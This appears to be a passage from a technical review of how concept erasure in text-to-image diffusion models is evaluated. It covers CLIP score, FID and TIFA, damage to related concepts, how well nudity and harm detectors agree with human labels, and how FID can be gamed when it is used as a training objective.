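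Structured benchmarks can also give different estimates of the size of a loss. On GenEval, AdvUnlearn lost only 10.2%. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from single-object prompts, where AdvUnlearn was as good as the base model. On two-object prompts, its success rate fell by 43%. Yousaf and colleagues' independent figures imply a 41% drop on the same task. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that AdvUnlearn's images often lacked the object named first.

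Some losses also differ a lot between studies, so a percentage from one study is not a fixed property of a method. MACE lowered the GenEval score by 15.9% here and by 40.5% in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, which cover fewer tasks and may have used a different version of the model.

### Eleven methods with nearly the same score

When several methods score close to the base model, the methods may have done no harm or the metric may be insensitive. Fuchi and Takagi (2025) faced this ambiguity in *Erasing with Precision* when they applied the EraseEval protocol to eleven erasure methods. They erased 18 concepts one at a time, including cats, golf balls, Monet's style, Pikachu and Emma Watson.

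EraseEval measures utility in two ways, both using about 1,000 COCO captions. The first is the share of the base model's CLIP score that the altered model keeps, capped at 1. The second measures how well the altered model preserves image quality. It uses CMMD in place of FID; both are distances between sets of images, but CMMD uses CLIP's features. This second score is 1 when the distance has not grown and 0 when the distance has at least doubled.

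Ten of the eleven methods kept at least 96% of the base model's CLIP score, averaged over each type of concept. Nine of those ten also scored at least 0.945 on CMMD, and the other, SPM, scored about 0.81. The eleventh method, SDD, kept only 34% to 40% of the CLIP score and scored zero on CMMD.

EraseEval's other two measures separated the methods far better. The first scores the similarity between machine-written descriptions of the images that the base and altered models produce from a prompt naming the erased concept. The second compares the images themselves, using prompts that hint at the concept without naming it, such as a description of a swirling starry night after Van Gogh's style has been erased. Each score is zero if the concept still appears. For erased objects, the methods' averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.96 on the first measure and from 0.28 to 0.66 on the second.

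Fuchi and Takagi conclude that CLIP score and metrics like FID fail to differentiate the methods. They also conclude that every method except SDD had little effect on other concepts, but they base this on those same scores. The measures that vary widely between methods don't show whether this second conclusion is right, because they mostly test whether the erasure worked and what replaced the concept, not whether images for unrelated prompts got worse.

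A retained CLIP score of 96% doesn't guarantee that removing golf balls left nearly all COCO prompts intact, though it may have. DES also retained 96% of its CLIP score, which fell from 26.5 to 25.5, but its TIFA score dropped by 6.2%.

### Damage to related concepts

An erasure method should be able to remove a model's ability to generate cats without removing its ability to generate tigers. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, which tests this with more than 100 concepts grouped by how they are related. The groups include concepts that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and pairs that people often mention together (sun and moon).

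The researchers erased one concept from each group, prompted the model for the others, and used CLIP as a classifier to check whether the requested concept appeared. These are the percentages for concepts that the model should have kept:

| Model | Look alike | Similar artists | Same category | Common pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.0 | 69.0 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | not compared here | 86.1 |
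| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |

Receler removed the target concepts most thoroughly in every group except common pairs. It also damaged related concepts the most in every group except look-alikes, where AdvUnlearn damaged them slightly more. UCE preserved related concepts best but left more of the targets in place.

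Classification only checks whether the main subject appears in the image. Amara and colleagues therefore also used Gecko, which scores an image using questions about it, much as TIFA does. On prompts for concepts that the interventions should have left intact, the base model scored 77.6. UCE scored 3.4 points lower, AdvUnlearn 9.0 lower and MACE 9.8 lower. All three drops were statistically significant.

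This is the only study of side effects described here that also asked people to judge the images. Eleven participants each saw 50 pairs of images of non-erased concepts, one from the base model and one from an altered model. For each pair, they chose the image with better quality, the one with fewer distortions and the one that matched the text better, or answered "neutral". They preferred the base model's images to those from both UCE and AdvUnlearn on all three questions, though for UCE the preference on matching the text was close to neutral.

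The participants were a small group from the researchers' own institution, so their responses are weak evidence of how much users in general would mind. The result is still useful because people noticed the difference even with UCE, the gentlest method in the table. Distortions contributed more to that difference than missing subjects did, and CLIP score was not designed to detect distortions.

The contrast with COCO scores is clearest for erased cats, which both EraseEval and EraseBench tested. In EraseEval, the CLIP score on COCO captions did not fall after MACE erased "cat", and CMMD was 0.96. EraseBench used a model trained on human feedback to rate how free images of related concepts were from visual defects, and the score fell from 87.7 to 73.5 after the same erasure. One prompt asked for a tiger on a rocky outcrop, and MACE's image had no animal. The two studies configured the methods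 differently, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the difference in prompts is the most likely reason the results differ so much.

Developers can try to protect related concepts by listing them in training as concepts to keep. When Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and similar animals to this list, the model generated those animals better, though still worse than before the erasure. The erased cats also began to reappear. Some damage to related concepts may therefore be unavoidable when a concept is removed thoroughly.

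Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested concepts closer to the erased one. They combined 79 kinds of object with sizes, colors and materials to get 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four images for each. After they erased "blue couch" with any of six methods, for example, the model could no longer generate a blue chair.

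Across all the concepts that should have survived the erasure, the unedited model produced the correct concept 92% of the time, according to CLIP classification, compared with 53% to 67% for the edited models. Three question-answering models gave similar figures. Accuracy was lowest for the concepts closest to the erased one.

The size of this drop is hard to reconcile with other results. SPM had the lowest accuracy here, 53%, but it kept 98% of its CLIP score in EraseEval and lost nothing on average in *Erasure or Erosion?*. Prompts such as "a small red wooden car" are more artificial than COCO captions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. The finding that nearby concepts are affected more is better supported, since EraseBench had similar results.

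Saha and colleagues also found that the attributes of an erased object can move to another object. After "couch" is erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant may produce a blue plant. The second object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of cases in the unedited model, and in 52% to 61% after erasure. CLIP score often misses swapped colors, so it is poorly suited to catching this error.

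### How averages dilute local damage

A general set of captions contains few prompts close to any one erased concept. Suppose a study uses 10,000 COCO captions, and 50 of them mention an animal that resembles a cat. The altered model leaves the animal out of all 50 images, and each of their CLIP scores falls by 8 points, from 26.5 to 18.5. The average over the whole set falls by

$$\frac{50 \times 8}{10{,}000} = 0.04$$

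and becomes 26.46. A table with one decimal place would show 26.5 before and after. A test on only those 50 captions would show the full drop of 8 points.

FID can dilute the damage even more. Suppose a share $p$ of the images changes, and their features shift by a vector $\Delta$ on average. The mean of the whole set then shifts by $p\Delta$. If the reference set is the base model's own images, the part of FID that depends on the means rises from 0 to

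$$\lVert p\Delta \rVert^2 = p^2 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

With 50 damaged images in 10,000, $p$ is 0.005 and $p^2$ is 0.000025, so the effect is one forty-thousandth of what it would be if every image had changed in the same way. With real photographs as the reference, the means already differ by some vector $m$, and the damage changes this part of FID by $2p\,(m \cdot \Delta) + p^2 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$. The first term is negative when the damaged images move the mean toward that of the photographs, so FID can even improve.

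The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of metric. If TIFA or human raters scored the same 10,000 images, the 50 failures would still be only 0.5% of the total, so a better metric doesn't solve this problem by itself. On the right prompts, even a plain CLIP score can be informative.

On COCO, the FID of ResAlign-s was only 0.79 above the base model's, and on T2I-CompBench++ it lost 5.7%. But its CLIP score fell by 15.2% on the neutral Six-CD prompts, and its score fell by 41.4% on the rewritten I2P prompts. These prompts ask for ordinary people, with no nudity. A company that used this method to remove nudity and tested only on COCO could easily miss that the model had become much worse at drawing people as users request.

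A benchmark's average can also hide damage in a single category. DES lost 4.7 points on TIFA overall but 13.0 points on food. Yousaf and colleagues present a chart in which DES's CLIP score is close to 0.30 in every TIFA category, and take this as evidence that CLIP score can't detect the loss on food. But the chart shows only the scores after the intervention, not the change from the base model. If food prompts scored higher than the others before the intervention, a score of 0.30 would reflect a drop. Researchers who want to locate damage should report the change in each category for every metric.

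### Collapse and false alarms

Large failures do show up in both scores. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, report these results for models altered to remove nudity, with 3,000 COCO captions for the general tests:

| Model | FID | CLIP score (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.35 | 0.313 |
| UCE | 37.41 | 0.311 |
| SalUn | 70.96 | 0.282 |
| Scissorhands | 172.88 | 0.223 |
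| EraseDiff | 307.70 | 0.179 |

EraseDiff's FID of 307.70 clearly shows a loss of utility. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe repetitive backgrounds, such as brick walls, from SalUn and Scissorhands, while EraseDiff tended to place a generic figure in the center whatever the prompt. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, these three methods also had the three worst FIDs. EraseEval's two utility measures also detected damage from SDD.

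The increase in FID varies a lot between studies, however. EraseDiff's FID was about eight times the base model's in one study and about four times in the other. SalUn's FID nearly doubled in Kumar and colleagues' tests but rose by only 29% in *Erasure or Erosion?*, where its T2I-CompBench++ score fell by almost half. The studies used different numbers of images and may have trained the altered models differently. If a paper reported only the 29% rise, readers could mistake the damage for moderate.

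These collapsed models help put small drops in CLIP score into perspective. EraseDiff kept 57% of the base model's CLIP score in both studies, even though its images had almost nothing to do with the prompts. On the hundred-point scale, the gap between a working model and a collapsed one was only 11 to 13 points. DES's one-point drop is a 4% loss measured from zero, but about a twelfth of that gap. A collapsed model's score depends on the version of CLIP and on how the model fails (SDD kept much less of its score), so this comparison is a rough guide and not a correction factor.

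FID can also give a false alarm. When Kumar and colleagues trained their own model, SafeDiffusion-R1, to avoid nudity, its FID rose from 37.35 to 52.28. Its CLIP score barely changed, at 0.311, and its GenEval score improved from 42.1% to 47.8%. Success on prompts for two objects rose from 40% to 61%. Judged by FID alone, this model would look considerably more damaged than UCE.

The researchers attribute the higher FID to training on generated images, which moved the model away from the photographs in COCO. Part of the improvement on GenEval comes from the training prompts, more than 7,100 of which resemble GenEval's. But a version trained only on nudity-related prompts still reached 44.1%, slightly above the base model.

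## Can automatic scores tell whether an image is harmful?

FID and LPIPS don't measure whether an image is harmful, and an image's CLIP similarity to a word like "nudity" is only a weak signal. Detectors built to find harmful images do much better. For nudity, at least one detector flags images at close to the rate that human labelers do. But flag rates depend on settings that differ between papers. A detector that works for nudity may also miss nearly every image that is harmful in some other way.

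### Scores with no notion of harm

FID and LPIPS measure differences, but neither formula distinguishes harmful differences from harmless ones. Both are also symmetric. LPIPS gives the same distance whether an intervention turns a picture of a naked man into one of a clothed man or a faulty update does the reverse. FID likewise stays the same when the generated and reference sets are swapped.

We also can't tell from the size of an LPIPS distance whether an edit removed harmful content. Adding a swimsuit to a nude figure removes the nudity but changes only a small part of the picture, so the distance can be small. The distance can be large when an edit leaves the figure nude but turns the bedroom behind it into a beach, because that changes most of the picture.

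FID measured against a set of harmless photographs might rise when a generator produces nude images. It would also rise if the images had new colors or simpler compositions, and Inception, the network FID uses to extract image features, has no category for people.

Unlike FID and LPIPS, CLIP score compares an image with a text, so evaluators can measure how closely an image matches "nudity". *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that suggest why this is a weak signal of harm. It gives CLIP similarities between that word and the names of eight body parts, presumably computed with the text encoder alone, since the values are far above those for an image and a text. The highest was 0.662, for female genitalia, and the lowest was 0.601, for the belly. Armpits (0.614) scored almost the same as male genitalia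 (0.618). If images follow the same pattern, a visible armpit could affect the score about as much as exposed male genitals. A low score is just as ambiguous, because an image of noise doesn't match "nudity" either.

Bui and colleagues still consider CLIP score the most suitable existing measure of whether a concept is present. They add that it is less reliable for explicit content because CLIP's training set contains none. They cite no source for this claim about the training set, and outsiders can't easily check it because the data is not public.

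Whatever images CLIP was trained on, its features carry enough information to detect much explicit content, though comparing an image with a single word makes poor use of it. *UnsafeBench* (2024), by Qu, Shen and colleagues, compared eight image classifiers on about 10,000 labeled images. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On sexual images, three classifiers that use CLIP features scored between 0.74 and 0.79, while NudeNet, which doesn't use CLIP, scored 0.62.

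### How the detectors work

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion makes many such comparisons. It stores CLIP vectors for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", "sex" and "porn", each with its own threshold. If $v$ is the image's vector, $c_i$ the vector of concept $i$ and $t_i$ its threshold, the checker flags the image when

$$\cos(v, c_i) > t_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

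Each concept has its own threshold because some concepts have higher similarity scores than others with images of every kind. The listed concepts are sexual, so the checker is unlikely to flag a picture of a stabbing.

Q16 also compares CLIP vectors, but it compares each image with only two stored vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. Its developers adjusted the numbers in these vectors directly, instead of writing them as words, until the two vectors separated a set of labeled photographs. Q16 assigns every image to the closer vector, even if the image has nothing to do with morality. An image with cosines of 0.24 to the negative vector and 0.23 to the positive one therefore counts as negative.

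According to Qu and colleagues, Q16 covers violence, hate and several other categories but not sexual content. Researchers therefore often pair it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either detector flags it. The pair catches more unsafe images than either detector alone, but it also produces more false alarms. If each detector independently flagged 10% of harmless images, the pair would flag 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them.

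NudeNet detects exposed body parts and returns a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. The researcher then decides how much confidence is enough and which parts count as nudity.

### Thresholds, body parts and seeds

Bui and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and applied four NudeNet thresholds to the same images. These are the percentages of images with at least one exposed body part, where EAP is their own method and CA is an earlier method called Concept Ablation:

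| Model | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 16.69 | 10.91 | 5.46 | 2.02 |
| CA | 13.84 | 9.27 | 4.74 | 1.68 |
| UCE | 6.87 | 3.42 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| ESD | 5.32 | 2.36 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| EAP | 3.64 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The base model's flag rate is eight times as high at the lowest threshold as at the highest. The relative reduction also varies with the threshold. ESD cuts the base model's rate by 68% at 0.3 and by 89% at 0.8, so the choice of threshold can make the same method look mediocre or very effective.

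The threshold can also change the ranking. ESD has fewer flagged images than UCE at 0.3 and 0.5, but more at 0.7 and 0.8. This reversal is weak evidence because strict thresholds leave few images to count. ESD has about 35 flagged images and UCE about 32 at 0.7, and they have about 11 and 10 at 0.8. EAP has the fewest flagged images at every threshold, which makes its lead much more convincing than a result at one threshold would.

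Papers also differ in what they count. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) report that their method reduced NudeNet detections from 612 to 105 on Flux.1, a newer model, at a threshold of 0.6. One image can contain several detections, so these totals may exceed the number of images flagged.

The ranking of methods can also depend on which body parts are counted. Bui and colleagues' counts include feet, bellies and armpits. Their method left the fewest exposed breasts and genitals, but not the fewest feet. Suppose method A leaves 10 images with exposed breasts or genitals and 5 with only bare feet, while method B leaves 5 and 20. Method A is better if all parts count, with 15 flagged images to B's 25, but B is better if only breasts and genitals count. A total that includes bare feet is a poor measure of harm, and it can penalize a method for drawing ordinary people at the beach.

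Even with a fixed detector, the result depends on the random noise from which each image starts. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested erasure methods on 200 explicit prompts. They used OpenNSFW2, a classifier that gives the probability that an image is explicit, and counted probabilities above 0.5 as failures. With one fixed seed per prompt, their change to the erasure method AGE seemed to increase failures slightly, from 13 to 15. With 20 seeds per prompt, which makes the test more reliable, the same change reduced failures from 374 to 308.

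### Human labels for nudity

Komaei Koma and colleagues also had people look for nudity. Five students labeled 22,000 images, 2,000 from each of eleven models, as nude or not. These are the failure rates for the base model and the five standard erasure methods, with the detector's rates calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Nude according to people (%) | Explicit according to OpenNSFW2 (%) |
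|---|---|---|
| Base model (SD-Turbo) | 50.85 | 51.30 |
| ESD | 19.25 | 20.00 |
| Receler | 18.10 | 16.88 |
| ACE | 13.75 | 13.98 |
| AGE | 8.35 | 9.35 |
| EAP | 7.05 | 7.43 |

The two rates differ by at most 1.3 percentage points across all eleven models. People and the detector also rank the models in the same order, except for one adjacent pair. This is good evidence that a detector can compare methods for erasing nudity, at least when the differences between methods are this large.

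The result doesn't show that the detector judges individual images correctly. People saw images from 100 prompts, the detector scored images from 200, and the paper doesn't report how often the two agreed on the same image. Misses and false flags can also cancel out. If 200 of 2,000 images are nude, and a detector misses 50 of them but wrongly flags 50 others, its flag rate is still the correct 10%, even though it missed a quarter of the nude images. If an intervention changes which errors are common, the same detector could get the rate wrong too. The result is also specific to OpenNSFW2 and isn't direct evidence about NudeNet, which many more erasure papers use.

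### Agreement on individual images

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared detectors with human labels on a random sample of 400 generated images from a study that covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Two annotators labeled each image as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched the resulting labels on 59.0% of the images, a multi-category classifier built on CLIP features on 73.5%, and OpenAI's commercial moderation service on 89.2%.

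With 400 images, sampling error is at most about five percentage points in either direction, so the ranking is secure. But a program that called every image safe would match the safety checker's 59.0% if 59% of the images were safe. The checker's score is low partly because it looks for sexual content and doesn't cover most of the other categories. On sexual images alone, its F1 score of 0.785 was the best among the smaller classifiers in Qu and colleagues' comparison.

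The moderation service is clearly the best of the three for a broad definition of harm, but it also labels almost all badly distorted images as safe. OpenAI can update the service at any time, so a later study may not get the same labels for the same images.

Leng and colleagues give one figure for all kinds of harm together. Qu and colleagues' older results show how much the kind of harm matters. Each cell in this table is an F1 score, and a dash means that the classifier doesn't cover the category:

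| Classifier | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – | – |
| Q16 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| MultiHeaded (multi-category) | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | 0.292 |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.210 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.423 |

LLaVA and GPT-4V are general vision-language models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Q16, the safety checker and NudeNet are still in use, so their rows remain relevant. Qu and colleagues used NudeNet to classify whole images as safe or unsafe, so its figure may not apply to counts of body parts.

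Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. Q16 missed 31% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones, while GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. In a study meant to show that a model has become safe, misses are the more dangerous error because they make the flag rate too low.

Some detectors also do worse on generated images than on photographs. The safety checker's F1 score on sexual content was 0.833 for photographs from the web and 0.727 for AI-generated images, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. Among the errors, Qu and colleagues found many generated images that showed nudity or violence in an artistic style.

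They tested this explanation on photographs that Q16, NudeNet or a third classifier had correctly flagged, using Stable Diffusion to repaint them in an increasingly strong oil-painting style. They discarded versions in which the content had changed. The classifiers were right less often as the style got stronger. Only 17 original photographs remained, too few to show how large the effect is. Still, the result means a flag rate could fall because an intervention has made explicit images look more like paintings.

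### Model judges

Many newer evaluations give the image to a large vision-language model along with a written definition of harm. The wording of that definition affects the result. GPT-4V's overall F1 score was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues only asked it to classify images as safe or unsafe. The score rose to 0.68 when they added their definitions, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to forget its own definition.

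Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) checked their automatic judge of harmful images before using it in *SPQR*, a benchmark that measures whether safety interventions survive later harmless training. They replaced Q16, which they considered unreliable, with LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model fine-tuned to moderate images, and used it together with NudeNet. Three people labeled 250 images from five categories: nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood. Against the majority label, the combination had an average F1 score of 0.87. It missed 11% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones.

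That is accurate enough to detect a large change in safety. For a model that rarely produces harmful images, however, false alarms could outnumber the real cases. The differences between categories (F1 scores from 0.82 for violence to 0.90 for brutality) are too uncertain to interpret, because each category has only about 50 images on average.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) studies images that are harmful because of what people can do with them. A forged bank record may contain nothing explicit or violent, and a friendly cartoon may give dangerous advice about medication. Three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) scored each image from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the prompt, how fully it shows the requested harmful content, and how useful it would be for the harmful purpose. The benchmark uses the average of their scores.

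Three people rated each of 300 images on the same questions. Their average ratings had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with the models' average scores, and differed from them by 0.20 to 0.35 points on average. These correlations are much higher than those of FID and CLIP score with human ratings of realism and prompt adherence.

However, the sample makes the models look somewhat better than they would be in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose images from across the range of scores, and images that differ a lot are easier to rank. In the benchmark itself, scores can be close together. For GPT Image 2, 95% of images scored above 4 for how fully they showed the requested harm, and the correlation among those images alone could be much lower. The human raters also worked from the same detailed definitions as the models, so the result shows that models can apply a given standard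 much as people do. People using their own standards might disagree more.

Other detectors did poorly on the same kind of image. Zhu and colleagues gave five dedicated safety models 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. From the image alone, the models caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of them. The lowest figure was for a version of LLaVA-Guard, a model family that did well in SPQR's test on nudity and violence. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% when told to check separate conditions for each harmful use. Under either approach, it flagged none of the 200 harmless images.

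A detector's agreement with people on one kind of harm is weak evidence of how well it performs on another. A study of nudity erasure can reasonably use a detector that people have validated on nudity. A company that claims its image generator is safe in general would need separate evidence for forged documents, dangerous instructions and any other harm the claim covers.

### When two detectors agree

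Some researchers support an automatic judge by showing that a second one gives similar results. In *FVH-Bench*, the scores of any two of the three models had a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.93. Zhu and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't show that the scores match human judgments, and they had to collect human ratings to check.

Two classifiers can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *UnsafeBench*, Q16 and GPT-4V both classified 58 hateful images as safe, including some with neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Four of the five smaller classifiers in that study use CLIP, so none of the four can use information that CLIP's features leave out. Large models may also share weaknesses because their training data overlaps.

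Suppose people consider 20 of 100 images harmful, and 10 of these are forged documents. Two detectors that recognize only the other 10 would agree on all 100 images, but both would miss half of the harmful images. Correlation can also fail to reveal shared errors. If two judges score every image exactly one point too high, their correlation is 1.

When few images are harmful, detectors also often agree by chance. Two programs that each flag a random 5% of images agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Two detectors can therefore agree on 90% of a model's benign images even if both are useless.

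Disagreement between detectors is more informative, since at least one of them must be wrong by any single standard. Researchers can use images on which detectors disagree to find where a detector fails, but they still need people to decide which detector is right.

### When people disagree

People don't always agree on what is harmful either. Leng and colleagues' two annotators had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.786. If each considered half the images unsafe, they gave the same label to 0.5 + 0.786 × 0.5 ≈ 89% of all the images. The moderation service agreed with their final labels almost exactly as often. By that measure, it may agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, although the final labels should be easier to match because the annotators' discussion will have removed some careless errors.

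In *UnsafeBench*, three of the researchers labeled the images themselves. Two independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and the third marked the images on which they differed. All three had read the same definitions, but the kappa for the group was only 0.47. Given how common each label was, that corresponds to agreement on roughly two thirds of the images. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether an image was clear enough to judge rather than whether it was harmful.

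Some disagreements are about what the image shows, and a larger image or a second look can settle those. Others are about what should count as unsafe. Qu and colleagues, for example, regard it as an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in an artistic style, and they chose to judge content regardless of style. If they had exempted art, many painted nudes would have been labeled safe, and some of the detectors' apparent misses would have counted as correct answers, with no change to the detectors.

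A majority vote turns both kinds of disagreement into a single label. Suppose three people label 100 images, agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. A detector that always matches the majority gets a perfect score, but it matches only 270 of the 300 individual judgments, or 90%, which is the most that any detector giving one answer per image could match. A detector that matches the majority on the first 70 images and the minority on the other 30 scores 70%, even though one of the three people gave the same answer as the detector on each disputed image.

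A single correct label is easier to defend for a narrow question, such as whether an image shows exposed genitals, than for a broad one, such as whether it is shocking or hateful. On broad questions, a detector's score partly measures how closely the detector matches the standard of the particular people who labeled the images. A safety study that reports such a score also needs to report who those people were, what definitions they used and how often they disagreed.

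## What happens when a model is trained to improve FID or CLIP score?

Training a model on FID or CLIP score usually improves the score, sometimes beyond the value for real photographs. The images may improve too, especially early in training, but they can also stay much the same or become visibly worse, so a better score alone doesn't show that the images have improved.

### Noise, extremes and gaming

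The Goodhart effect can arise in at least three ways, one of which is selection on noise. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model that are all equally good, and chance shifts each measured CLIP score with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.19 points above the true value. This advantage disappears if the developer scores that version again on new images generated with other random seeds.

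A score can agree with people on ordinary images and still fail on unusual ones. Extreme optimization for the score can push a model toward images unlike any on which researchers have checked it. The model then scores high with every random seed, so testing with new seeds doesn't help. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Deliberate gaming means improving the score without trying to improve the images. To demonstrate this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID by matching the mix of ImageNet classes, and Ghildyal and Liu gamed LPIPS with tiny pixel changes. Gaming and extreme optimization exploit the same weaknesses, so a gaming experiment shows which weaknesses ordinary training could exploit, but not how often it will.

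### Visual noise with a good FID

FID's most basic weakness is that it compares only means and covariances. Suppose a single feature follows a standard normal distribution among real images, with mean 0 and variance 1. Among generated images, a coin flip sets the same feature to −1 or +1. The mean is again 0 and the variance is again 1, so

$$\mathrm{FID} = (0 - 0)^2 + (1 - 1)^2 = 0$$

The two sets are nevertheless very different. About 38% of the real images have a value between −0.5 and 0.5, and none of the generated images do.

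In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that for any distribution of features that varies at all and has a finite covariance, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance. If the features aren't normally distributed, the normal distribution with that mean and covariance is an example. If they are, a non-normal distribution can be constructed to match, as with the coin flip. A better encoder doesn't remove this weakness, because the FID formula compares only means and covariances.

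Chen then exploited FID by optimizing pixels directly. Starting with 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels wide and high, Chen used gradient descent to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features closer to those of an ImageNet reference set. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a separate set of real ImageNet images. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images. Kernel Inception Distance, a related score that also uses third moments, was about zero for both the noise and the real images in the ImageNet test.

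The experiment's design partly explains the size of the gap. The 58.6 is the distance between two sets of real images, so most of it is probably sampling error, which is large with only 512 images. Chen also fitted the noise images to the same reference set used to score them, including its chance peculiarities, which gave them an advantage. They might no longer score better than the real images against a fresh reference set. But developers often score models against fixed, public reference statistics, so they could fit a model to those in the same way.

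A generator is also more constrained than a set of 512 images that can each be adjusted separately, because it has to produce new images from any random seed. Chen's experiment shows that FID can give noise a better score than photographs, but it doesn't show that a trained generator would end up producing noise.

### FID as a training objective

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained generators directly on FID. Their method, FD-loss, solves the problem that a reliable FID requires tens of thousands of images, while a training step can usually process only about a thousand. When the researchers instead computed FID from only the 1,024 images in each step, training made it worse, raising it from 3.31 to 3.84.

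FD-loss instead keeps running averages over many steps. Before training, the researchers compute the mean and covariance of the real images' features once. They also generate 50,000 images from the base model to give the running averages a sensible starting value. Each step then generates 1,024 new images. If $\mu_b$ is the mean of their feature vectors and $M_b$ is the mean of each vector times its own transpose, the averages become

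$$\mu_g \leftarrow \beta \mu_g + (1 - \beta)\mu_b, \qquad M_g \leftarrow \beta M_g + (1 - \beta) M_b$$

with $\beta = 0.999$. The covariance follows as $\Sigma_g = M_g - \mu_g \mu_g^\top$. The step puts $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ into the FID formula and changes the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the result. It treats the contribution of earlier images as fixed, so it only has to trace the effect of the weights on the 1,024 new ones.

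A new batch makes up 0.1% of the average, and its weight halves after about 690 further steps. The estimate therefore uses hundreds of thousands of images, though each step takes no more compute than a normal one.

The researchers applied FD-loss to pMF-B, a small model that generates pictures of ImageNet's classes in a single step. Training on Inception features lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81. ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 when compared with the reference, which is ImageNet's separate training set. The generated images probably scored better than real photographs because the generator had been trained to match the reference statistics, not because its images were more realistic.

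### Checking with six encoders

To see what FID missed, Yang and colleagues computed the same kind of distance with other encoders. Raw distances from different encoders are on very different scales, so they divided each by the distance for real validation photographs. For an encoder $\phi$, generated images $G$, training photographs $T$ and validation photographs $V$,

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G, T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V, T)}, \qquad \mathrm{FDr}^6(G) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(G)$$

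The six encoders are Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. Real validation photographs score exactly 1, and lower is nominally better. These are results for pMF-B after training on different encoders:

| Images | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio | Six-encoder score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
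| Trained on Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Trained on SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

The DINOv2 and CLIP ratios are held-out metrics for these models because neither was used in training. Training on Inception cut FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on SigLIP 2 more than doubled FID but halved the CLIP ratio and lowered the DINOv2 ratio even more. A developer who chose by FID would have rejected the SigLIP 2 model. DINOv2 is a more independent check on that model than CLIP is, because CLIP and SigLIP 2 both learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 did not learn from text.

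The six-encoder score favors the model in the last row because three of the six encoders were used to train that model. The average also depends mostly on the encoders with the largest ratios. For the base model, SigLIP 2 contributes 38% of the total and Inception 2%. Every ratio still compares only means and covariances, so the coin-flip problem applies to all six.

Yang and colleagues describe a ratio of 2 as twice as far from the training set perceptually. But the Fréchet distance in these formulas is squared, so a ratio of 2 means about 1.4 times as far in the encoder's features. No human ratings connect that figure to how different the images look to people.

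### Human votes and a stress test

Seventeen people also compared images directly, casting 2,929 votes. Each vote was between two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class. In all three generator families, people preferred the models trained with FD-loss to their base models. But they still preferred real photographs to the best of the trained models, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs.

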